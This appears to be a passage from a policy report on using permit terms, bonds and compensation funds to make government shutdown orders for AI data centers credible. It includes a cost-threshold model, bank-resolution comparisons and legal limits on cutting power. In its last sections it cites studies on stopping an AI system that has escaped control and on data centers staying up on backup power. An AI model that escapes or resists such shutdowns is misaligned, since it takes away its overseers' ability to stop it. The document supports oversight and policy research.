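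A court can also find a rushed order unlawful because of how the government issued it. In March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for three months, and a court later ruled the order for RWE's Biblis plant unlawful, partly because officials had not given the company a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a company to object only after an order took effect. American courts generally accept this delay in a genuine emergency if a prompt hearing follows.

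Evidence of harm should matter more for AI than it did in most of these cases. Germany could close its reactors without proving that they had become more dangerous, but it had to pay for breaking its promises. The brickyard owner in Los Angeles received nothing because the city could cite the smoke and dust. A government that wants to stop a data center without paying will need records of what the AI models running there did. This is a good reason to require incident reports and preserve the models' weights, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

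Permit terms are the easiest of these to arrange in advance. A state could require, as a condition of every new data center permit, that the operator suspend some or all computing if a named agency finds a defined danger. An owner that built under such a permit could hardly claim that it expected uninterrupted operation. The Supreme Court tests that limit decommissioning bonds would also require the condition to be closely connected to the risk, and a waiver of all compensation would probably fail them. The condition would not cover campuses that already have permits, whose owners invested without such a warning.

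## Whether money set aside would make a shutdown order credible

A permit condition that allows a shutdown will not influence an owner who expects the government to back down. Carrying out an order could leave the public with bills, anger lenders and cut off users, and the owner knows this. Money set aside before construction would remove some of those problems, so it might make the threat of an order more credible.

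### Why owners may doubt the threat

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A policy can be a government's best choice when the government announces it but not when the time comes to act. People who expect the government to change its mind ignore the announcement.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it says it will not pay for flood defenses. But once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders expect this, so they build anyway. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives a similar example from bank regulation. A government that has promised never to rescue a bank may find a rescue cheaper than a collapse.

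A large data center is in a similar position to the houses. A government might say in 2026 that it will close any campus that runs a dangerous model. By 2031 the campus may have lenders, a county that relies on its taxes and thousands of businesses that use its computers, all of which make closure more costly. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists society's dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies among the developments that could leave governments without the option of restraining AI. Barnett considers the companies' influence reversible but the dependence difficult to reverse.

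Investors seem to have expected the German government to drop its proposed levy on carbon emissions from old power plants. The levy, proposed in March 2015, would have fallen mainly on lignite. After strong opposition, the government decided in June to pay €1.61 billion to move 2.7 GW of lignite plants into a reserve instead. Hagen, Jaakkola and Vogt (IAEE Energy Forum, 2019) describe a study of how the shares of two lignite owners, RWE and E.ON, responded. Neither the proposed levy nor the switch to compensation had a visible effect, but the shares fell by more than 20% on news that the payments might break EU rules.

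Investors had presumably expected compensation all along, but the fall was worth far more than €1.61 billion, so other news probably contributed. Hagen and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, that companies may not trust a promise of compensation because a government cannot bind its successors to pay it. A fund that already holds the money would be easier to trust.

No published proposal appears to use financial assurance to make an AI shutdown order more credible. The nearest ones cover harm caused by AI rather than the cost of shutting it down. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for AI developers, based on the nuclear industry's. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government program that would charge developers fees and cover them against catastrophes too large for private insurers.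 The AI Kill Switch Act contains no bond or fund. The case for using financial assurance to support shutdown orders is therefore inferred from other industries, and nobody has tested it.

### A simple model of the decision

The model below is an original illustration and does not come from the literature. It assumes that a government carries out a shutdown order if

*H > U + K + wL + S,*

where

- *H* is the harm that the government expects the order to prevent
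- *U* is the unfunded public cost, such as clearing an abandoned site or paying for idle power lines
- *K* is the compensation that the government owes and must pay from its own budget
- *L* is what owners and lenders lose after any compensation, and *w* is the weight that their political influence gives to each dollar of that loss
- *S* is the value of the service that users lose

The expected harm has to exceed the right-hand side. If *w* is 0.2, the government treats a $10 billion loss to owners and lenders like a $2 billion cost to itself. The expected harm is a probability multiplied by a loss, so a 1% chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster counts as $10 billion.

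| Prepared in advance | Term it reduces | How |
|---|---|---|
| Decommissioning bond | *U* | Pays to clear the site if the owner does not |
| Utility collateral | *U* | Pays for some or all of the idle lines |
| Prepaid compensation fund | *K* and *L* | Pays what the government owes, and reduces private losses |
| Plan for moving users | *S* | Shortens the time without service |

A dollar in a decommissioning bond lowers the threshold by a dollar only if the owner would otherwise have left the public to pay. A hyperscaler that can easily afford to clear its own site creates almost no unfunded cost, with or without a bond. A dollar in a compensation fund lowers the threshold by a full dollar if the government legally owed that dollar. If the government owed nothing, the payment only reduces a private loss, so the threshold falls by *w*.

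The model can also help predict when a government will pay compensation that it doesn't owe. Each dollar paid from taxes adds a dollar to *K* and takes *w* off the weighted private loss, so paying makes an order easier only if *w* is greater than 1. Germany planned to compensate its coal plant owners even though its parliament's research service had concluded that it was not liable. Hagen and colleagues link this generosity to the importance of lignite in eastern regions with weak economies and a lot of political attention, so *w* was probably above 1 in this case.

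### The numbers for the illustrative campus

The next table applies the model to a permanent shutdown order. The assumptions are that a special-purpose company owns the campus and cannot pay for anything, that the government owes no compensation because the owner's legal claim is weak, and that users need six months to find computing elsewhere. The private loss is the owner's unrecovered spending, with nothing deducted for resale. Revenue stands in for the value of the service.

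| Term | Soon after opening | End of year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the site (*U*) | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Unpaid cost of lines (*U*) | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Compensation owed (*K*) | None | None |
| Private loss (*L*) | $50 billion | $15 billion |
| Six months of lost service (*S*) | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| **Threshold if *w* = 0.2** | **$23.6 billion** | **$5.6 billion** |
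| **Threshold if *w* = 1** | **$63.6 billion** | **$17.6 billion** |

Even at the high estimate of $614 million, a cleanup bond alone makes little difference for a $50 billion campus. If *w* is 0.2, the bond lowers the threshold by about 3% when the campus is new and 11% at the end of year 5. Adding enough utility collateral to cover the lines raises those reductions to 7% and 25%. If *w* is 1, the bond and collateral together lower the threshold by only 3% and 8%.

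Removing all the unfunded public cost would therefore change the decision only if the expected harm fell within a narrow range, and nobody can estimate the danger from an AI model precisely enough to know whether it does. With *w* at 0.2, that range is $22.0 billion to $23.6 billion for a new campus and $4.2 billion to $5.6 billion for the older one.

The bond could matter more if a state or local government had a say in a shutdown order, because the same bill would be a much heavier burden on a smaller government. In a county of 50,000 people, $614 million is about $12,000 per resident. A county facing that bill would have good reason to lobby against the order, even if the sum were trivial to the federal government.

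The age of the chips affects the threshold much more than the bond does. Even if no one sets money aside, the threshold falls by $18 billion between opening and the end of year 5. But if the owner then buys another $30 billion of chips, it rises again to about $22 billion. A government would therefore find it easiest to close a campus just before the owner replaces the chips.

A short order is also far easier to carry out than a permanent one. If a new campus stopped for one month, users would lose about $2 billion of service, and about $0.6 billion of the owner's investment would depreciate unused. With *w* at 0.2, the threshold would be about $2.1 billion. The cleanup bond would not lower it, because a site that will reopen in a month does not need to be cleared.

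### Who might stop opposing an order

The case for setting money aside is that fewer people would have a reason to fight a shutdown order. Electricity customers would not pay for idle power lines, and towns would not be left with the fuel tanks. Both groups can put pressure on politicians through elections and public hearings, so they may have more influence than their dollar losses suggest.

The best evidence that paying the losers helps comes from coal. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) identified 43 countries that had promised to stop using coal power by a certain date. Every country with at least 20 GW of coal plants and a relatively ambitious promise also had a compensation policy. Governments planned to pay about $209 billion in all, and countries that promised to avoid more emissions tended to pay more.

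Every country in the study that tried an ambitious closure of a large coal fleet paid compensation, so these figures do not show whether such closures would have failed without it. Another 20 countries with smaller fleets and little or no mining planned no compensation, and the Netherlands is not paying the owners of its newer plants, which must stop burning coal by 2030. Shutting one data center may be more like these smaller cases.

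Outside a group of international partnerships, 65% of the money Nacke and colleagues could trace was for development in coal regions, 23% went to coal companies and 6% went to support for workers. If governments spent the money where opposition was strongest, opposition from local communities mattered more than opposition from owners. A data center employs far fewer people than a coal region, so a county's main lasting loss from a shutdown would be tax revenue. A cleanup bond does not replace that revenue, but a tax agreement could provide for a year or two of payments after a shutdown order.

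There may also be a limit on what taxpayers will accept. In the study, compensation that countries funded themselves never exceeded 0.1% of GDP a year, which would be roughly $30 billion in the United States. Full repayment for a single new campus would cost $50 billion. A government could afford to repay one campus in full but could hardly promise the same to every campus.

Lenders would be harder to win over than towns or electricity customers, because neither a cleanup bond nor utility collateral repays a loan. They would still oppose a shutdown order unless a separate fund covered their losses.

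### A fund designed for shutdown orders

A fund designed for shutdown orders would have to pay for keeping a campus safe and idle as well as for clearing it. No government has created such a fund, but existing rules and proposals contain most of the provisions it would need.

The first part is a permit term in which the owner would agree, before construction, that a named authority could suspend some or all computing if it found a defined danger. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* proposes a similar clause for power approvals that would let a city reduce or temporarily cut a data center's electricity in an emergency such as a heat wave. A clause about dangerous AI would need a state or federal decision-maker, because few cities have staff who can evaluate a model. The clause should also bind later owners, tenants and lenders, and confirm that minimum power charges continue during a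 suspension.

The second part is a wind-down account for each campus. The table gives a rough budget for a stop of 12 months.

| Use | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum charges for power | $102 million | The campus's contract |
| Sealing the racks or moving them to storage | $36 million | $10,000 per rack |
| Guards, cameras and inspections | $20 million | Assumption |
| Replacement computing for essential users | $200 million | A tenth of one month's revenue when the chips are new |
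| **Total** | **$358 million** | |

A bond for this amount would cost about $14 million a year at the 4% rate assumed for a new special-purpose company. This bond and the $614 million cleanup bond would together cost about $39 million a year, which is less than a day's revenue for a new campus. A letter of credit or a trust would suit this account better than a surety bond, because a government might need the money within days.

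**Chip storage.** The simplest way to store the chips is to unplug them and leave them in their racks. Inspectors could confirm that they stayed off by using cameras, visiting the site or measuring its power use, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But unplugging a whole data center also stops any important non-AI computing there, according to the same study. A permit could prevent this by requiring separate halls and power feeds for AI chips.

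Leaving the chips with their owner should also reduce the risk that a court treats the order as a physical taking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, similarly leaves chips in large data centers under private ownership if inspectors can monitor them. Storing the chips in a guarded warehouse would make a secret restart harder, but it would also lower their resale value.

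The chips keep losing value in either kind of storage. If their owner writes them off over five years, $30 billion of chips loses $500 million of book value a month, or $6 billion in a year, which is many times what the wind-down account holds. The permit should therefore let the owner sell the chips to another monitored site if a stop looks likely to last.

The account should pay first for securing the chips, fuel and batteries, then for moving essential users, and then for power charges. Anything left could go toward clearing the site if the order became permanent. Owners and lenders should have no claim on the account until all this work is complete. Otherwise, the money could be lost in a bankruptcy after the order, while the site still needed it.

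Someone other than the company should decide whether the danger justifies an order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that many let the company judge whether the trigger for action has been met. Only Korea and Vietnam had risk-based triggers that did not rely on the company's own judgment. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, expire after a short time unless the agency shows a new need for it, and set conditions for restarting.

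A fund could include a financial check on unjustified shutdown orders. The agency could stop the computers immediately, but a panel of judges and technical experts would have 14 days to decide whether the danger met the permit's definition. If it did, the fund would cover the costs of the shutdown. Otherwise, the computers would restart and the agency would repay the costs from its own budget. This would lower the government's cost for justified orders but not for unjustified ones.

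**Compensation for owners.** A fund for owners' losses would have to be separate and much larger. Over its first five years, the illustrative campus has, on average, $32.5 billion of spending left to recover. Suppose 20 such campuses share a fund that pays 20% of this, or $6.5 billion, to any campus that the government closes for good. If each campus has a 1% chance of closure in a year, an annual levy of $65 million per campus would cover the average cost. The fund would collect $1.3 billion a year, enough for one payment every five years. An order that closed all 20 campuses would require $130 billion.

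Such a fund would also do little to make a shutdown order credible. If the government owed the owner nothing and *w* were 0.2, paying out $6.5 billion would lower the threshold by only $1.3 billion. The fund would help much more if a court might order the government to pay, because it would then lower the threshold by the full $6.5 billion. A government would have the best reason to create one if it wanted to remove chips from a site, because it would probably have to buy them.

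### Keeping essential services running

For a new campus, lost service is a much larger obstacle than the cleanup bill. A plan for moving users that cut the interruption from six months to one would lower the threshold by $10 billion, about six times the unfunded public cost. At the end of year 5, when the chips earn much less, the same plan would lower it by $1 billion.

Banks provide a model. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have expected the largest banks to plan for their own resolution, which means winding up or restructuring a failing bank while its essential services continue. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international group of central bankers and regulators, explained in its *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2016) that a bank needs contracts, management, staff and money that will keep shared services such as computer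 systems running after it fails. The guidance applies whether the bank runs a service itself, gets it from another company in its group or buys it from an outside supplier. An AI company's computing can likewise come from its own campus, an affiliated special-purpose company or a rented cloud, so the guidance would be fairly easy to apply to AI companies.

Regulators have since added detail. The authority that handles failing banks in the euro area updated its own guidance in January 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Single Resolution Board updates its guidelines on continuity of critical activities* (2025). It explains how banks should identify and map their services, assess the risk of interruption and document their contracts. A similar plan for an AI campus could work like this:

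1. The operator lists the customers whose loss of service could endanger lives or stop payments, water or power.
2. Each of them chooses a fallback, such as an older model, another company's model or trained staff.
3. Other data centers agree in advance to make room for this work, perhaps by pausing the training of new models.
4. The operator and its essential customers practice the move every year.

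Pausing other work is much cheaper than keeping spare computers idle. At $50 billion per 1,000 MW, even 100 MW of idle capacity would cost about $5 billion to build. Training a new model can usually be paused for a few weeks to make room for work that cannot wait, such as a hospital's. This would fail if an order covered most large campuses, since there would be nowhere to move the work.

The comparison with banks is limited because bank resolution keeps the same services running under new control, while a shutdown order may aim to stop the service itself. If the model itself is dangerous, moving it to another campus would not help, so users would need a different model. If the danger comes from training a new model, existing ones can keep running. Barnett favors allowing this because it would make restraint less economically damaging and less politically difficult.

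Some of these ideas appear in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A company that received an order would also have to notify users, as far as practicable, and tell them how the order might affect them. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service without the AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorizing payments. That seems sensible, because a hospital knows which of its tasks can't wait and its AI supplier may not.

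Officials may not use a plan even when they have one. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. They thought a merger would be less disruptive, according to The Asian Banker's *Some lessons for crisis management from recent bank failures*. The plan would have imposed losses on more of the bank's creditors and so required less public support.

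Starling Insights' *FSB Reports on Credit Suisse Rescue* (2023) reports that the FSB defended the plan's value, saying it had given the Swiss an "executable alternative". This is a fair point, because a government with a workable second option can refuse bad terms. But BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) says the same review raised questions about why the authorities had not chosen resolution. They had the legal powers and years of preparation, but still preferred to spend more public money. A government could likewise leave a shutdown fund unused because it prefers another option.

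### Objections to the idea

Insurers may refuse to cover a government's decision to close a data center. Property insurance commonly excludes losses from government seizure, and an insurer would struggle to estimate the chance of a political decision that could affect every campus at once. This is a serious problem for compensating owners, but a smaller one for cleanup. A surety bond covers the owner's failure to clear the site, and its terms can apply whatever the reason for closing. Cash in a trust doesn't depend on an insurer. The government could also act as the insurer, as Trout proposes for catastrophes, but it would then be insuring companies against its own orders. Unless the fees covered the full cost, taxpayers would pay the rest.

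Owners might also build abroad. The bond and the wind-down account would cost about $39 million a year, which is unlikely to drive anyone away. But the permit term could lead lenders to charge more, and one extra percentage point on $30 billion of debt would cost the owner $300 million a year. Moving would also make AI harder to control. Barnett counts the spread of chips to more countries among the main threats to future restraint. A national rule would stop states from competing to offer the weakest terms, and export controls could limit how many chips leave. But the objection remains serious until other countries with plenty of electricity adopt similar terms.

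The flood plain example leads to a third objection, that compensation encourages people to build where they shouldn't. Suppose a campus would make a $5 billion profit if it kept running but lose all $50 billion if the government closed it, and the chance of closure is 10%. The owner expects to lose $0.5 billion on average, so it does not build. If a fund promises to repay the full $50 billion, the owner expects to gain $4.5 billion and builds, even though the danger to the public is the same.

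A levy that reflects the risk would correct this. The fair price for that promise is 10% of $50 billion, or $5 billion, which returns the owner to an expected loss of $0.5 billion. The 10% is hard to estimate. Trout suggests surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Even if the levy is priced correctly, a company that has paid it has less reason to avoid a shutdown. The fund should therefore pay nothing to a company that caused the danger or hid evidence of it, though it could still pay a landlord that had no control over its tenant's models.

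Setting money aside for shutdowns would make it easier for a government to stop a dangerous model, but also to punish a company that has angered the president. The June 2026 order against Anthropic makes this a reasonable fear because, as Perez notes, the government disclosed no specific national security finding. Charging uncertified orders to the agency's own budget would discourage some abuse. It would not stop a government that cared more about hurting the company than about the cost, so a court would also need the power to lift an order quickly.

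Finally, with or without a fund, the government may not be able to enforce a shutdown order simply by cutting the power. If a dangerous AI system is confined to data centers, shutting it down is technically fairly simple, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The law and the backup generators are bigger obstacles. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's power quickly enough to stop an AI system that had escaped control. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

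Grid emergency powers do not solve this, because an order to use backup power relieves the grid but leaves the computers on. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a federal emergency order in October 2026 allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to use backup power.

Colgan and colleagues add that officials might quickly ignore legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization. In the model, the expected harm would be so large that no bond or fund could affect the decision. Money matters most for the moderate dangers that Colgan and colleagues consider, when officials know where the system is running and have time to worry about the cost.

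Even then, a shutdown may fail for lack of technical means or legal authority rather than money. Perez used two AI models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. When the system could act on its own and someone could in principle have stopped it, the technical means to do so were usually missing. For economic and social harms, legal authority was usually missing. A shutdown fund provides neither, so it would be useful only alongside equipment that can carry out the order and a law that authorizes it.
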